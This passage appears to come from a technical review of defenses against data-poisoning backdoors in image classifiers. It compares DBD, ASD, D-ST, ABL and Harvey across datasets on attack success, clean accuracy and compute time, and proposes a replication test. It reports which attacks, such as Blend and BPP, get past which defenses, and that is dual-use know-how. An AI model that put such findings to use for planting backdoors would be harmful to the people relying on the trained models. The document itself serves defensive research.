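| 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

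The guarantee can never exceed half the number of classifiers, and the first two rows reach or nearly reach that limit. The guarantee is also pessimistic because its key assumption, identified in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), is that a single changed label can always change a classifier's vote. A classifier trained on 50 labels may often give the same answer with one of them wrong.

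For a backdoor, the relevant prediction is on the triggered image. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting guarantees cover backdoors only if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. If a voting ensemble trained on correct labels classifies a triggered frog image as a frog, an attacker who changes fewer labels than the guarantee's limit cannot change the prediction to "cat".

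This suits clean-image attacks. GCB's smallest attack on CIFAR-10 changed 45 labels, far fewer than the 392 in the table. But the 392 comes from images without a trigger, and the vote may be closer on triggered ones. FLIP's attack with 1,000 changed labels exceeds the maximum of 500 that 1,000 classifiers can guarantee against.

The SS-DPA guarantee does not cover stamped images, even if the attacker alters only one. All of the classifiers use an encoder trained on every image, so one altered image can change the features behind every vote. It can also change the sorted order and move other images into different groups. Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof of their own guarantee keeps the features fixed, so it does not support their suggestion that the guarantee covers clean-label attacks. They reason that making an image's features disagree with its label is equivalent to changing the label,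 but an attacker who alters an image may change its features in a way that no label change could reproduce.

Levine and Feizi have a version for altered images, in which each classifier trains from scratch on its own group. On CIFAR-10, half of the test images were safe against nine added or removed samples, and clean accuracy was 70.2%. Altering an image counts as removing one sample and adding another, so this covers only four altered images.

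An encoder trained elsewhere could improve on that because it doesn't depend on the defender's images, so an altered image would affect only the group it left and the group it joined. The same proof would apply to linear heads on the frozen features, as long as a fixed rule assigned each sample to a group independently of the others. With 1,000 classifiers, the guarantee could cover at most 250 altered images, or 0.5% of CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi did not test this combination.

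## Protection, accuracy and compute in independent tests

In its original tests, DBD reduced the success rate of dirty-label attacks to roughly the level of ordinary error. Four other groups have since run it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 or a close variant. Their results roughly agree for BadNets but conflict completely for the Blend and input-aware attacks.

### Five sets of results for DBD

The table gives attack success rates with DBD on CIFAR-10.

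| Study | Poisoning rate | Target class | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 5% | Cat | 0.96% | 1.73% | 0.39% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 5% (BadNets) | Airplane (BadNets) | 1.25% | 1.96% | 0.95% | not tested |
| Gao and colleagues | 5% | Cat | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues | 5% | Airplane | 2.6% | 100.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
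| Zhao and Wressnegger | 10% | Airplane | 14.65% | 99.91% | 15.27% | 83.23% |

Each of the four later groups was introducing a rival defense (NONE, ASD, CGD and Harvey, in the order of the table), so they had little reason to get the best results from DBD. This bias does not explain the pattern, because Wang and colleagues had the same incentive and still found that DBD kept the success rates of all six attacks below 2%.

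Two of the comparisons are uneven because they tuned some defenses but not DBD. Gao and colleagues searched for the best settings for ABL and two other defenses but ran DBD and ASD with fixed settings. Zhao and Wressnegger tuned ABL and a defense called CBD but left DBD and D-ST at their defaults. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't choose settings by measuring attack success. The fixed settings are therefore closer to what a defender would use, although they may be poor choices for datasets on which nobody has tuned DBD.

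### ASD and D-BR in a shared test

Xu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of DBD and ASD, using 11 attacks on a PreActResNet-18, a ResNet-18 with its layers in a slightly different order. They used BackdoorBench's implementations where these existed and the original code otherwise. Six were dirty-label attacks with stamped or altered images, including SSBA (also called ISSBA), which hides a pattern in the image, and BPP, which reduces the image's colors.

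| Attack | No defense | ABL | DBD | ASD | D-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.8% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Blend | 99.8% | 4.4% | 100.0% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 96.9% | 81.2% | 2.6% | 8.8% | 60.2% |
| Input-aware | 94.9% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 84.8% |
| SSBA | 97.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| BPP | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 85.5% |

ASD did worse here than in its original tests, where no attack succeeded more than 1.7% of the time. The input-aware attack succeeded 19.8% of the time, up from 1.3%, and WaNet 8.8%, up from 1.7%. Still, only BPP defeated ASD outright, while both BPP and Blend defeated DBD. Zhao and Wressnegger compared only defenses that need no clean images, which excluded ASD, so their results can't be used to check these.

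BPP defeated all four training-time defenses in the table, but five methods that repair or retrain a backdoored model after training cut its success rate below 5%, including CGD at 0.3%.

The input-aware attack's 0.0% success rate against DBD is below the roughly 1% that ordinary errors would produce, so the model probably learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target class.

### Other networks and datasets

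Zhao and Wressnegger ran the main independent test of D-ST. They poisoned 10% of each training set, and every attack succeeded at least 98.5% of the time without a defense. Each cell gives the attack success rate with DBD, then with D-ST.

| Dataset and network | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.7% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.2% | 99.9% / 55.5% | 83.2% / 22.0% | 15.3% / 99.7% |
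| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 6.6% / 100.0% | 14.2% / 98.9% | 7.8% / 99.8% | 98.2% / 99.7% | 8.9% / 98.8% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 40.9% | 99.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 67.3% |
| GTSRB, WideResNet-16-1 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 32.0% | 10.5% / 98.8% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 14.0% / 71.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 100.0% / 0.2% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 97.6% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 26.3% |

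Harvey kept the success rate of each of these attacks below 2%. DBD stopped none of the attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, where its clean pool contained nearly all of the poisoned images.

D-ST did better on Tiny-ImageNet but failed against every dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 with the small WideResNet. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that this network is too small to learn the clean task fully while D-ST is splitting the data. However, D-ST does not always fail with this network. It stopped two attacks completely on GTSRB, which is an easier dataset.

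Even an accurate split did not always protect D-ST. Under the Blend attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the split missed only about 70 of the 5,000 poisoned images, yet the attack succeeded 55.5% of the time. Turner and colleagues needed about that many poisoned images to plant a backdoor.

The 10% poisoning rate probably made these tests harder for both defenses. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues varied the rate from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10. For most attacks, success after DBD or D-ST rose with the rate. They explain that a defense that splits the data misses more poisoned samples when the data contains more of them. By contrast, fine-tuning a finished model on clean images sometimes worked better at 10% than at 5%. Wu also co-wrote the papers on DBD and D-ST, so a bias against these defenses is unlikely.

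Wu and colleagues also measured how often a defended model assigns a triggered image to its true class, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. Across the 16 defenses they tested, models usually predicted the true class on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB when the attack failed, but often did not on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Much of that gap is ordinary inaccuracy, since the same network trained without poisoned data or a defense correctly classified only 71% of clean images on CIFAR-100 and 58% on Tiny-ImageNet.

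### Why DBD either works or fails completely

The four later studies contain 46 tests of DBD against BadNets, Trojan, Blend, WaNet, the input-aware attack, SSBA and BPP. Attack success was 15.3% or lower in 28 of them and 83.2% or higher in the other 18. By contrast, 7 of the 25 results for D-ST fell between those two values.

Gao and colleagues attribute DBD's failure to training the head on all the given labels. But this step is part of DBD's standard procedure, so it can't by itself explain why the input-aware attack succeeded 100% of the time in one study and 0.0% in another. The encoders may also have differed in how clearly their features revealed the trigger.

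A self-reinforcing split would explain the gap better. DBD selects data repeatedly, so a slightly better or worse first pool can lead to complete success or failure. D-ST splits the data only once, which fits its more varied results. However, backdoors tend to be all-or-nothing even without a defense, because a modest number of false labels can bring attack success close to 100%. The gap is therefore only suggestive evidence that DBD's repeated selection is responsible.

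Zhao and Wressnegger tested whether a better split would make DBD effective. Replacing symmetric cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy reduced the poisoned share of the clean pool from 11.6% to 6.6% under Blend and from 11.6% to 4.2% under the input-aware attack. Blend still succeeded 96.8% of the time, which is unsurprising because a pool of 25,000 images that is 6.6% poisoned still contains about 1,650 poisoned images. The input-aware attack's success rate fell from 83.2% to 53.3%, which shows that a modified DBD can produce an intermediate result.

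### Settings that could explain the conflict

For Blend on CIFAR-10, several obvious explanations look weak:

- **Poisoning rate.** Xu and colleagues used the same 5% rate as Huang and colleagues, and DBD still failed.
- **Target class.** Wang and colleagues targeted airplanes with BadNets, as in the two studies where DBD failed. They don't state the target for Blend, but if it was the same, an easily recognized target class is not enough to defeat DBD.
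- **Length of pretraining.** Zhao and Wressnegger's longer pretraining (1,000 epochs instead of 100) is probably not enough to explain their result, because Gao and colleagues seem to have used 1,000 as well. Their pretraining took 30,000 seconds, which would be 300 seconds per epoch if they ran only 100. An epoch of MixMatch took 83 seconds on the same dataset, and SimCLR should not need over three times as long. DBD nevertheless stopped Blend in their test.

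Differences in the poisoned data could still explain some of the results. About a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images that Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned already belonged to the target class, and they suggest that such images help DBD relearn the backdoor. Their dirty-label tests were therefore partly clean-label, which may explain why even BadNets and WaNet reached about 15%. But this can't explain the failures that Gao and colleagues found on GTSRB and ImageNet if their attack poisoned only images from other classes.

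Xu and colleagues note that recasting WaNet and the input-aware attack as data poisoning often requires extra noise samples, which are altered images that keep their correct labels. These samples make the trigger more specific and may also change what the encoder learns. Two studies can therefore use the same attack name and poisoning rate but train on quite different data.

Chance could also affect the results. The DBD tables give one figure per test and don't show how much results vary between runs. If a setting defeats DBD in half of all runs, a single run will make DBD look either fully effective or ineffective.

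### A test that could settle it

A replication could begin by running both the original DBD code and BackdoorBench's version on two sets of Blend-poisoned images, one made by each code base. The original code is public, and BackdoorBench offers poisoned datasets for download. If both versions fail only on the same set of images, the attack's settings are responsible. If only one version fails, and it does so on both sets, the implementation of the defense is responsible.

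All four combinations should use the same:

- network, pretraining length and random alterations
- target class and poisoning rate
- trigger strength
- share of poisoned images taken from the target class
- number of correctly labeled noise samples, when the test moves on to WaNet and the input-aware attack

The researchers could then change one setting at a time. They should also measure the amount of poison in the first clean pool and the attack success of the head at the end of stage 2. High attack success then would support Gao and colleagues' explanation. If attack success was low but the pool contained many false labels, stage 3 would be the more likely source of the backdoor.

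Testing each of the four combinations with five random seeds would require 20 runs. At the DBD speeds that Xu et al. and Zhao and Wressnegger report, these would take between 150 and 385 hours on CIFAR-10. That is a lot of compute for a student project, but a research group could easily manage it.

### Loss of clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, DBD usually lowers clean accuracy by two to three percentage points. Wang and colleagues measured losses of 2.6 to 3.4 points under BadNets, Blend and WaNet. Gao and colleagues measured an average loss of 2.7 points for DBD and a loss of 0.9 points for ASD.

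Xu and colleagues found that DBD did not reduce accuracy, which averaged 92.0% over the six dirty-label attacks with DBD and 91.7% without a defense. DBD's accuracy was similar in the other studies, but their undefended models reached about 94%. The apparent loss of accuracy from DBD therefore depends partly on how well the researchers train the undefended model.

Losses are larger on other datasets and networks. The averages below cover the six attacks that Zhao and Wressnegger tested, including the label-consistent attack. They are recalculated from the individual results because some of the paper's printed averages do not match those results.

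| Dataset and network | No defense | DBD | D-ST | Harvey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.8% | 91.8% | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 89.8% | 69.3% | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 97.3% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 96.6% |
| GTSRB, WideResNet-16-1 | 96.7% | 72.9% | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 57.0% | 51.3% | 56.1% | 57.1% |

With the small network on CIFAR-10, DBD tripled the error rate, from about 10% to 31%. The same network is much more accurate with D-ST and Harvey. DBD probably does worse because a small encoder learns weak features without labels, which leads to a poor choice of labels for the final stage.

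Ranking all classes together could make this worse. If the encoder barely recognizes some classes, few of their images will have a low enough loss to enter the clean pool, and the final model will get few labels for those classes. ASD had this problem when it ranked all classes together from the start. The same problem might explain DBD's lower accuracy on GTSRB, where some signs are much rarer than others. Gao and colleagues measured 90.8% accuracy with DBD, compared with 97.4% without a defense and 97.0% with ASD. Accuracy figures for each class would show whether DBD is less accurate on the rare signs.

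These drawbacks apply even if the data is clean. Wang and colleagues trained two older networks on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 to study natural backdoors, which are patterns that make a model predict one class although nobody planted them. DBD lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 86.3% for Network in Network and from 90.8% to 86.4% for VGG-16. It gave almost no protection against the natural triggers, which worked 87.5% and 68.5% of the time with DBD, compared with 87.6% and 71.9% without it. This is unsurprising because the dataset contained no false labels to discard.

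### Where the computing time goes

DBD was the slowest defense in all four studies that timed it on CIFAR-10. The table converts their figures to hours.

| Study | Ordinary training | ABL | ASD | D-ST | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.89 | not tested | not tested | 5.27 |
| Gao and colleagues | not stated | 0.89 | 2.78 | not tested | 12.74 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.60 | 2.03 | not tested | 7.49 |
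| Zhao and Wressnegger | 0.52 | 0.56 | not tested | 1.76 | 19.25 |

DBD took 6.6 to 37 times as long as ordinary training in the three studies that timed both. ASD took 7.3 times as long and D-ST 3.4 times. Hardware and the length of training differ between studies, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than those between rows. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, DBD took 114.13 hours, compared with 3.19 for ordinary training, 10.59 for D-ST and 5.68 for Harvey.

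Gao and colleagues timed each of DBD's stages separately, in seconds:

| Dataset | Pretraining | Training the head | Final stage | DBD total | ASD total | ABL total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 80 | 15,770 | 45,850 | 9,990 | 3,200 |
| GTSRB | 23,000 | 57 | 15,580 | 38,637 | 8,210 | 2,275 |
| ImageNet subset | 180,000 | 350 | 42,750 | 223,100 | 27,030 | 3,855 |

Pretraining took 65% of DBD's time on CIFAR-10, 60% on GTSRB and 81% on the ImageNet subset. DBD took 4.6 to 8.3 times as long as ASD, and 14 to 58 times as long as ABL. ASD saves time mainly by skipping pretraining, since its epochs of semi-supervised training take about as long as DBD's.

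ABL's advantage is smaller if the defender has to tune it. Zhao and Wressnegger tried six values of its loss threshold, which would take about 3.4 hours on CIFAR-10 at the speed of their runs. That is less than a fifth of DBD's 19.25 hours, but the defender would also need a way to tell which of the six models was safe.

With ASD's meta-split, Gao and colleagues cut the final stage of DBD from 190 epochs to 25. At 83 seconds per epoch, this would save about 13,700 seconds on CIFAR-10, or 30% of the total, leaving around 32,200 seconds. DBD would still take more than three times as long as ASD. On the ImageNet subset, the same change would save only about 17%.

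A defender could also use ordinary supervised training instead of semi-supervised training in the final stage. Zhao and Wressnegger found that in Harvey, the semi-supervised method MixMatch took six times as long as supervised training and changed clean accuracy and attack success by at most about a point. DBD keeps fewer labels than Harvey, so dropping the unlabeled images might hurt it more.

Pretraining takes more compute than any other part of DBD, but the defender can sometimes reuse the resulting encoder. Pretraining doesn't depend on the labels, so one encoder can serve for several runs on the same images with different clean-pool sizes or corrected labels. Any backdoor weakness in that encoder would carry over to every run.
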